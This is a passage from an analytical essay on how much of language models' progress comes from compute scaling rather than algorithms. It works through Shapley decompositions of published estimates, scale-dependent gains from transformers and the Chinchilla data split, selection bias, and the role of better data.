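or about nine months. The same calculation for parameters gives almost 12 years. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates of improvement add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. The 8.4 months quoted earlier is the median from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

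They chose this equation from about 90 versions by cross-validation. They fitted each version to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the model left out, and repeated this for every model. The chosen version had an average squared error of 0.0486. Another version had an error of 0.0485 but needed two more parameters. Versions with no algorithmic progress had errors of at least 0.063, which is good evidence that something besides scale improved over time.

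The Shapley calculation then divides the fall in predicted perplexity among the equation's four factors. Two of them, more parameters and more data, together make up compute scaling. The table shows the shares from the March 2024 version of the paper, except in the last column, which gives compute's total share from the version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year.

| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Compute in total | Compute, NeurIPS version |
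|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59% | 57% |
| RNN to Transformer (2018) | 40.8% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 29.2% | 67% | 69% |
| RNN to GPT-2 (2019) | 42.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | 21.8% | 75% | 68% |
| RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% | 81% | 76% |
| RNN to Gopher (2021) | 48.4% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 19.3% | 78% | 79% |
| LSTM to Transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% | 79% | 83% |
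| LSTM to GPT-2 | 65.8% | 21.2% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 87% | 88% |
| LSTM to GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 89% | 90% |
| LSTM to Gopher | 63.2% | 22.3% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 86% | 86% |
| Transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 95% | 95% |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 93% | 93% |
| Transformer to Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% | 87% | 87% |

The RNN is a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer is a 2018 research model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli, and Gopher is a large model from DeepMind.

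The paper's headline result attributes 60–95% of the gains to compute scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. These ranges span the lowest and highest rows of the table. They are not confidence intervals, because each row uses the central estimates and ignores their uncertainty. The NeurIPS version adds that the shares are "for illustrative purposes only".

### Why the same paper also supports 58%

The earlier calculation with logarithms gave compute a 58% share, just below the bottom of the headline range. The results differ mostly because the 58% uses the growth trends of the whole field over nine years, while the table compares particular pairs of models. The equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, so their contribution depends on how much time passed between two models, while compute's depends on how much bigger the later model was. The 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 appeared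 less than five months apart, so the equation could give algorithms little credit, regardless of what researchers at OpenAI had invented.

The step from the 2018 Transformer to GPT-3 shows how large the effect is. The following rough calculation, which Ho and colleagues don't publish, uses their coefficients and the models' published sizes.

The Transformer had 247 million parameters and learned from a dataset of 103 million tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Parameters grew about 700-fold and text about 2,900-fold, so their product grew about two-million-fold. That is twice the growth in compute that Ho and colleagues estimate for 2014 to 2023, but these two models appeared only 20 months apart. Compute would have grown about tenfold in that time if it had followed the field's trend of doubling every six months.

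In the fitted equation, this scaling divides the parameter term by 700^0.068, or about 1.56, while 20 months of better parameter efficiency divides it by 1.007. Scaling divides the data term by 1.38, and efficiency divides it by 1.06. Scaling's Shapley share is 98% of the fall in the parameter term and 84% of the fall in the data term. The loss is the sum of the two terms and Shapley values are additive, so scaling's overall share must lie between these figures. If the terms start at the same size, the overall share is 92%, close to the 93% in the published table.

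The table below repeats the calculation with compute growing at the field's trend and the growth divided equally between parameters and text.

| | Actual models | Same 20 months at the field's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters | 700-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Growth in training text | 2,900-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Growth in their product | 2 million-fold | 10-fold |
| Compute's Shapley share of the fall in loss | 92% | 65% |

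The algorithms are the same in both columns, so most of the gap between 92% and 58% comes from the choice of models. The rest arises mainly because doubling the parameters lowers the fitted loss more than doubling the text does, while nearly all the fitted algorithmic progress is in the use of text.

The two-million-fold figure overstates the growth in actual training operations, because models with small training sets are usually trained on them many times over. But even if the Transformer was trained on its text 100 times, compute still grew about 20,000-fold, far more than the trend. The paper's table also dates GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, to 2021. The published shares fit the real 20-month gap better than a three-year gap. In this calculation, data efficiency gets 7% of the credit with a 20-month gap and about 12% with a three-year gap, compared with 6.4% in the published table.

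The 92% is a fair description of these two models. GPT-3 was better than the 2018 Transformer mostly because it was far larger and was trained on far more text. But using that share to forecast a typical year would be a mistake, because a typical year has no such jump in scale.

The same reasoning applies to the finding that algorithms' relative contribution has fallen over time, which Ho and colleagues attribute mainly to faster growth in compute. Their equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, which leaves little room for another explanation. In a separate test, they allowed the rate to differ before and after a cutoff year. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, the later rate was much faster, but with the other four cutoffs the difference was usually small. They found no strong evidence of a dramatic speed-up and no clear sign of a slowdown.

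The NeurIPS version also lowers compute's logarithmic share, by about eight points, but keeps the headline estimate of 60–95%. Its preferred equation implies that the compute requirement halves every 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), instead of every 8.4. If compute doubles every six months, compute's share is then 50%, with a range of 35% to 65%. Combining the results of all the equations in the comparison gives a halving time of 7.5 months (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5) and a share of 56%, with a range of 22% to 79%.

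### What "year" includes

Both studies use the calendar date as a proxy for algorithms, so their estimates of algorithmic progress include the effects of better data and of changes in how researchers test models.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%. Differences in testing can have effects at least as large. Undoing the odd formatting in one of the text collections improved perplexity by about 10% in one case, and splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words improved one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. The switch to parts of words probably made progress look faster around the time of the first GPT models. Ho and colleagues don't think such differences explain their overall result, since testing methods are unlikely to have improved enough to add 10% every year. Adding a term for vocabulary size shortened the halving time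 only from 8.4 to 8.0 months.

Context length, the amount of earlier text a model can use when it predicts the next token, may matter more. A rough calculation by Ho and colleagues suggests that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Much of this should count as algorithmic progress, since researchers developed many techniques to make long contexts practical. But longer contexts also require more computation, so the boundary between algorithmic progress and added compute is unclear.

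The training text of older models creates a bias in the other direction. Many of these models were trained only on the training portion of the dataset they were later tested on, while most newer models were trained on general web text. The older models' training text therefore closely resembled the test, which makes them look better for their size and may hide some of the later progress.

The halving time also depends on how training data is defined. The main analysis counts each token once, even if the model trained on it several times. Counting the repeats gives a median halving time of 3.5 months if the researchers drop models with an unknown number of passes over the data, and 9.1 months if they assume that those models made only one pass. The 3.5-month estimate has a 95% interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but they would give quite different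 shares to compute and algorithms.

A date also can't show which inventions mattered. In a separate test, Ho and colleagues added a term for whether a model was a transformer. They estimated that using the transformer design was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. This estimate still relies on comparing models that differed in many other ways.

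### Compute and dates rise together

Because scale and algorithms improved together, an equation can predict performance well without dividing the credit correctly. Suppose every model had twice the compute of the previous year's model. A fit that attributed all the improvement to compute would then predict just as well as one that attributed all of it to the date.

Real models vary enough in size within each year to avoid this extreme. The researchers' data cover more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a small 2022 model can be compared with a large 2019 one. But cross-validation does little to prevent the problem, because it only tests predictions. The ten best versions of the equation predicted about equally well, yet their pooled estimates of the halving time ranged from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

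The problem is worse for the division between the two kinds of efficiency. Neither time coefficient differs significantly from zero:

| Time coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter efficiency | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| Data efficiency | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

However, the two estimates are negatively correlated across resamples of the data, so their sum varies less than either estimate alone. The sum was positive in 95.2% of 1,000 resamples. Researchers can therefore use the model to detect algorithmic progress, but not to determine whether it improved the use of parameters or of data.

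In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the overall rate changed much less. The last two efficiency columns of the language table are therefore best read as one. Similarly, the image study's year coefficient for data is 0.019, with an interval that includes zero, so it is less certain that algorithms mostly improved the use of compute than that algorithms improved overall.

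One way to address these doubts is to look at the data without the equation. Ho and colleagues found models that matched the performance of three earlier ones and measured how quickly the compute needed had fallen. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. These estimates broadly agree with the main result, but each comes from few models, and the longest halving time is about 2.5 times the shortest.

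### Better laboratories may choose different amounts of compute

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption could bias the estimated rate, because developers choose how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are.

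If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes the whole advantage of their models to data, including the part that came from hidden differences in algorithms. It therefore overestimates the value of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias can also go the other way. A developer with much better algorithms might already lead the market with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for more. Big datasets then look less useful than they are, and the equation overestimates algorithmic progress.

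Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithm quality. In a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The equation's estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the error depends heavily on how much developers' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

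Whitfill compares the equation with controlled experiments to judge the direction of the actual bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is the time coefficient divided by this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the estimated rate about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to the overall rate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and compute's logarithmic share from 58% to 93%.

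Ho accepts in the Epoch AI essay that the rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". I think ninefold is too pessimistic, even if the criticism is right.

Whitfill calls the figure a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The calculation corrects the data exponent but keeps the old time coefficient, although selection would bias both. Whitfill's own equations show how they are connected:

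true time coefficient = 0.036 − (0.37 − 0.04) × yearly growth in ln(data)

If selection explained the whole difference between 0.04 and 0.37, the true time coefficient would be negative whenever datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. Datasets grew much faster than that, so algorithms would have been getting worse for a decade. This result comes from a simplified model that ignores the number of parameters, but it suggests that selection explains only part of the difference.

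The missing floor probably explains another part. If a loss of 3 includes a floor of 1.7, then reducing the reducible loss by 10% reduces the total by only 4.3%. Fitting an equation without a floor therefore gives smaller exponents. It also shrinks the time coefficient by about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, which determines the rate of progress, hardly changes. Ho and colleagues tried a version with a floor and found similar exponents. But their fitted floor was close to zero, far below the 1.7 to 2 found in other studies, so the test is inconclusive.

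They attribute the small exponent to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes.

The direction of the bias is still unknown, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign algorithms or compute at random. Another option is to find outside events that changed how much compute developers used without changing their algorithms.

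### Later estimates

Most later work measures the rate of algorithmic progress instead of dividing past gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the selection problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of LLaMA models, whose members share the same algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to 50-fold. At fixed compute, capability would rise by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, compared with the 0.55 units a year gained by the best models. Compute's share of that gain could therefore be from under 10% to over 80%.

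MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much faster rate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models released from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and includes post-training. This rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which can be much faster than the rate at which better algorithms raise the best performance.

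OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test. According to Epoch AI, this implies that algorithms became two to five times as efficient each year. The result also comes close to an observation of new algorithms with old compute, one of the two missing combinations that a Shapley calculation needs. The other, GPT-3's algorithms with 2025 compute, remains a guess.

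None of these studies gives new Shapley shares. But the main model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has no interaction to divide, so the 46% share calculated earlier is also its Shapley share.

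## Scale-dependent algorithms: when the interaction is large

The equations behind the published Shapley estimates treat a year of algorithmic progress as equivalent to multiplying compute or data by a fixed amount, however large the model. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training old and new kinds of language model at a range of sizes. They found that the biggest algorithmic change of the period, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, helped much more with a lot of compute than with a little, so part of its benefit depended on having both the better algorithm and more compute.

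### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain in small models

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components, one at a time, for older ones. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

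| What the component does | Older version | Modern version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales the numbers passed between layers | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Adjusts the parameters during training | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Records the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Transforms numbers inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sets the size of the adjustments over time | Several | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

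The full modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for three improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 3 for better training text, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design that divides part of a network into many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplying all four factors gives a gain of about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is about 290 times as large.

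### Two changes that matter more at scale

To find out whether the missing gain appears only in larger models, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of LSTMs and a series of transformers on the same web text. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and each type had its own tuned learning rates. The reducible loss, with C for training compute in FLOP, followed these lines:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

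2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

modern transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

Ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of a modern transformer's. Loss falls almost as steeply for the 2017-style transformer, which has older versions of four components, so nearly all of the change in slope came from replacing the LSTM with a transformer. The LSTM and modern transformer lines cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

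The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022, the DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train models to compare the two rules. They put both into the Chinchilla team's formula for loss:

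L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The formula's optimum is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. The table shows how many times less compute the better split needs to match Kaplan's, calculated from the equation that Gundlach and colleagues derived.

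| Compute used under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

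At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and the scale-invariant changes together 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total's logarithm, and the switch to transformers alone for 72%. The total is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they think better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the slopes could explain the gap.

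These figures come from the latest version of the paper. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold total, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. The total halved between the two versions, but the percentage hardly changed.

The 88% is a share of the algorithmic gain, not compute's share of progress. Some of that 88% would remain without more compute, because transformers also beat LSTMs in small models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only 20-fold, which is 37% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The other 63% became available only as compute grew.

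Tillman's notes for Forethought make a similar comparison using an earlier version of the paper. The gain was 21,400-fold when extrapolated along the actual growth in compute to 2025, so efficiency doubled about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs, so progress at that scale since that change looks much slower.

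### Four corners from two fitted lines

Gundlach and colleagues don't divide the credit between compute and algorithms, but their lines can supply a value for each of the four combinations of algorithm and compute. The calculation below extends the lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP. The paper doesn't include this calculation, and nobody has measured the values in the right-hand column.

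| Reducible loss | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.26 | 0.775 |

The total fall is from 2.88 to 0.775. Compute's share of it depends on the order and on the unit.

| Unit | Compute first | Compute second | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of reducible loss | 58.7% | 81.5% | 70.1% |
| Reducible loss | 73.5% | 70.6% | 72.0% |

In the earlier example for 2014 to 2023, the gains were scale-invariant. Taking the logarithm of loss removed the interaction, while with raw loss the shares from the two orders differed by 28 percentage points. Here they differ by 23 points with the logarithm and only three with raw loss.

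The sign of the interaction also depends on whether reducible loss is measured on a logarithmic or a raw scale. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer removes 21.5% of the reducible loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 42% at 10²² FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, which measures percentage changes, the transformer helps more with more compute, so the interaction is positive and makes up 23% of the total improvement. On a raw scale, the transformer reduces the loss by 0.62 at 10¹⁷ FLOP (21.5% of 2.88) and by 0.56 at 10²² FLOP (42% of 1.33), so the interaction is −3% of the total.

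Some unit between these two must make the interaction zero. Raising the reducible loss to the power 0.88 does so for these four corners, but the interaction is no longer zero if the upper level of compute is 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10²². With scale-invariant gains, by contrast, the logarithm makes it zero for every pair of compute levels.

The Shapley shares in the two units differ by only two percentage points, but compute's share in log loss is the average of two very different numbers. Increasing compute would have produced 59% of the actual improvement in log loss for a developer who kept using LSTMs, and 82% for one who used modern transformers from the start.

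Neither of those orders matches history exactly, because developers switched from LSTMs to transformers partway through the growth in compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the two original transformers, translation models from 2017, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If compute had grown with LSTMs up to one of those levels and with modern transformers from then on, its share of the fall in log loss would be 75% for a switch at the lower level and 71% for a switch at the higher one. This calculation follows the idea of the Divisia index.

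### Logarithmic shares need a place to measure from

The problem remains when we add logarithms, which requires only the growth in compute and a compute-equivalent gain. Compute grew 100,000-fold in this example, but the transformer's gain depends on where the analyst measures it and on which network's compute serves as the unit, because the two lines have different slopes.

| How the gain is measured | Gain | Compute's logarithmic share |
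|---|---|---|
| Extra compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer at 10²² FLOP | 3,250 | 58.7% |
| Compute a transformer saves in matching the LSTM at 10²² FLOP | 340 | 66.4% |
| Extra compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer at 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37 | 76.1% |
| Compute a transformer saves in matching the LSTM at 10¹⁷ FLOP | 13.5 | 81.5% |

All four gains come from the same two lines. The first gain is close to the published total of 3,360, which applies at slightly more compute.

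The top and bottom rows reproduce the two sequential answers for log loss. In the top row, the LSTM's compute first grows by five powers of ten, from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would then need another 3.51 powers of ten to match the transformer at 10²². Both steps lie on the LSTM's line, where every power of ten removes the same percentage of the loss, so compute's share is 5 / 8.51, or 58.7%. In the bottom row, both steps lie on the transformer's line. The switch from LSTMs equals 1.13 powers of ten of compute, and compute itself grows by five, so its share is 5 / 6.13, or 81.5%.

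The middle rows measure the algorithmic gain along one line while compute changes along the other. Each gain is reasonable for its own purpose, but the resulting shares match neither order. Taking logarithms therefore still requires a choice of order, which is now hidden in how the gain is measured. If a paper publishes a compute share without stating where and in which unit it measured the gain, that share could be any of the four.

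### Choosing the reference algorithm

The same problem affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over transformers without mixture-of-experts stays at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against that second baseline is zero.

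The growth in the first measure comes entirely from compute. On the fitted lines, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage, measured in LSTM units, by 2.4. Compute growth of 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce the 63% annual growth without any new discoveries. A forecaster who expects this rate to continue may be right about the comparison with LSTMs, but can't infer from it whether next year's models will use compute more efficiently than today's.

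Byrnes gives a similar example. Suppose transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted transformers in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes, the measured algorithmic gain would still rise tenfold over seven years, or by about 39% a year. Byrnes thinks this explains much of the rapid progress that Ho and colleagues estimated.

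A reader of the essay replied that the method used by Ho and colleagues need not lead to this mistake. Their data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute, so a statistical fit could detect whether later transformers were no better than earlier ones of the same size. That is a fair defence of a fit to transformers alone. But Ho and colleagues fitted one constant rate of progress to a period that begins with recurrent networks, and the later models in their data are mostly also the larger ones. An advantage over recurrent networks that grows with scale can therefore look like steady progress over time.

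The zero in the comparison with ordinary transformers is uncertain because it assumes mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain grows with compute. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, they predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, only 0.85 billion of them active for any token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters. After both were trained on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better, with less than a seventh of the compute.

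Other estimates may be lower partly because the two designs need different training. Tian and colleagues found that the best mixture-of-experts model for a given compute budget uses less compute per token than the best ordinary model and trains on more text. Giving both the same amount of text can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. If their result holds, more of the algorithmic gain depends on scale than the 88% suggests. Gundlach and colleagues leave a proper scaling study of mixture-of-experts to future work, and note that newer ways of increasing the number of experts fall outside the period they studied.

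Post-training may depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can't work if the model never answers correctly, and very small models may fail too often to learn from it. The Forethought notes describe strong scale dependence as likely here, but there is no fitted line like those for pre-training.

### When algorithms depend on one another

Algorithmic improvements can also interact with each other. If one innovation doubles efficiency and another triples it, the usual assumption is that both together give a sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on four of the components in the ablation table, leaving out the optimizer. Based on the ablations, switching all four to their modern versions should have given a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The 21.7-fold prediction and 7.9-fold measurement mentioned earlier are for the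 whole move from the LSTM to the modern transformer.

The second result adds little independent evidence, because the same four components cause nearly all of the excess in both cases, making each prediction about 2.7 times too high. The first measurement also depends on the method. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead of fitted lines, they got 2.7-fold for the four components, much closer to 3.55, and 5.9-fold for the whole move from the LSTM.

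They call the gains sub-multiplicative, a pattern that can arise in ablations when innovations depend on one another rather than duplicate one another's work. Suppose two components are useless apart but give a fourfold gain together. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each ablation gives a factor of four, and multiplying them predicts a sixteenfold gain. This counts the same gain twice, as in the invented example with error rates, where the two losses added up to more than the whole improvement.

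Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, an old component may do more damage in a modern transformer than it did among the components of its own time. Adding modern components one by one to the old transformer could give a product that is too low instead of too high. Testing them in both directions would show how much credit depends on the order.

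Data and model designs show a similar discrepancy. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han report that between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The product is 44-fold, but they measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. In test scores, however, the two effects were mostly additive, as described earlier. The interaction again depends on whether gains are measured in performance or equivalent compute.

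For a compute share, the safest algorithmic gain is therefore one that compares the complete old system with the complete new one.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Cunningham and colleagues write that the results "show conclusively" that capability isn't simply algorithms multiplied by compute, although they add that growth in compute may have steered researchers towards scale-dependent algorithms. "Conclusively" is too strong for frontier models, though the difference in slope is clear in small ones. The fitted exponents have 95% intervals of at most ±0.001, and the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer is 0.026. But those intervals describe only how well a straight line on logarithmic axes fits the runs, and the line may not stay straight beyond them.

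Anson Ho, first author on the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts much of the argument in the Epoch AI essay but objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the transformer runs no more than about 10¹⁸. The scale dependence might be stronger or weaker in larger runs. Ho would like to see the experiment repeated with larger models, and reports that the models were small mainly because of a shortage of compute.

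Machine translation results allow a rough check at intermediate scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that the original transformers were 20 to 50 times as efficient as the best rivals. The lower figure comes from a comparison with a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Extending the fitted LSTM and transformer lines to that amount of compute gives a gain of about 90-fold. The tasks and networks differ too much for a real test, but the comparison supports a large gain and gives some reason to suspect that the extrapolated gain is too high.

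Small errors in slope have large effects over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their 3,360-fold total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they didn't hold that loss fixed, the range was 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the altered lines no longer fit the measured losses. Changing the assumed minimum loss had much less effect.

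Compute's share is less sensitive to the LSTM's slope than the transformer's gain is. In the four-corner calculation, suppose the LSTM's line is tilted around its value at 10¹⁷ FLOP so that the difference in exponents changes by 25%. The transformer's gain in LSTM units moves from about 570 to 27,000, while compute's Shapley share of the fall in log loss moves only from 73% to 67%. The share changes less because the logarithm compresses the error and because compute's contribution doesn't depend on the LSTM's line in the order where compute changes second.

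The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned learning rates separately for each network, confirmed that a second layer made the LSTM worse, and stopped using dropout, a standard technique, after finding that it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they couldn't search thoroughly at every size, and they acknowledge that better settings might change the slope. Their training procedure also let the LSTM learn connections across only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use 128.

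A redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, does much better. It keeps the LSTM's step-by-step memory but can train on many tokens in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the transformer using 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained with between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute throughout that range. One reason is that its memory takes less computation than a transformer's comparisons between tokens, especially in long passages, which leaves more compute for a bigger model.

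This doesn't contradict the result for the older LSTM, because the xLSTM has modern components and training methods. But it does mean that the shallow slope is specific to a particular design from around 2012 rather than common to all recurrent networks. The older LSTM is the right reference if "old algorithms" means what developers knew in 2012. If it means what LSTMs could have become with another decade of work, the old corner at 10²² FLOP might be far better than 1.33.

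The list of innovations is also incomplete. Another reader of Byrnes's essay named more than a dozen techniques from recent models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the Muon optimizer, which may contribute about a factor of two on its own. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023, the same period as the 22,000-fold estimate, and that most of the important omissions came later.

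Data is a more serious omission, because it improved during the same period and could interact with compute in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste, while large models can learn from almost anything useful. The Forethought notes cite a study in which filtering helped when compute was small but hurt when compute was large enough. If the gains from better data shrink as compute grows, they create a negative interaction in log loss, which would offset some of the positive interaction from transformers.

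Data also plays a large role in Byrnes's rough accounting for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. These are guesses, but they fit the finding that changes to the network since the first transformers have done fairly little for small models.

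Scale dependence also can't explain progress in periods when compute hardly grows. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause of progress in the year before the Epoch AI essay.

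## Whether compute and algorithms are separate factors

To divide progress between compute and algorithms, an analyst has to classify each improvement as one or the other, which is hard for better data, distillation and reasoning. Even if every improvement could be classified, growth in one factor may have caused progress in the other.

### More data and better data

Erdil and Besiroglu counted extra data separately from compute, while Ho and colleagues counted the two together. Counting them together raises compute's share of the progress between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L from 50% to 75%.

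Better data is harder to classify as compute or algorithms, though researchers usually count it as algorithmic. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this label hides the main cause of recent progress, which is better data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to text that experts or other models produce for specific tasks. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, although Llama 2 probably knows more about things no benchmark tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

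The example doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge offered no measurements, but proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

Patel and Han later ran a larger experiment of this kind, the grid of model recipes and text collections described earlier. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes, so data accounts for about 66% of the total when the two separate gains are added on a logarithmic scale. This is the best evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from small models, which probably benefit most from careful filtering.

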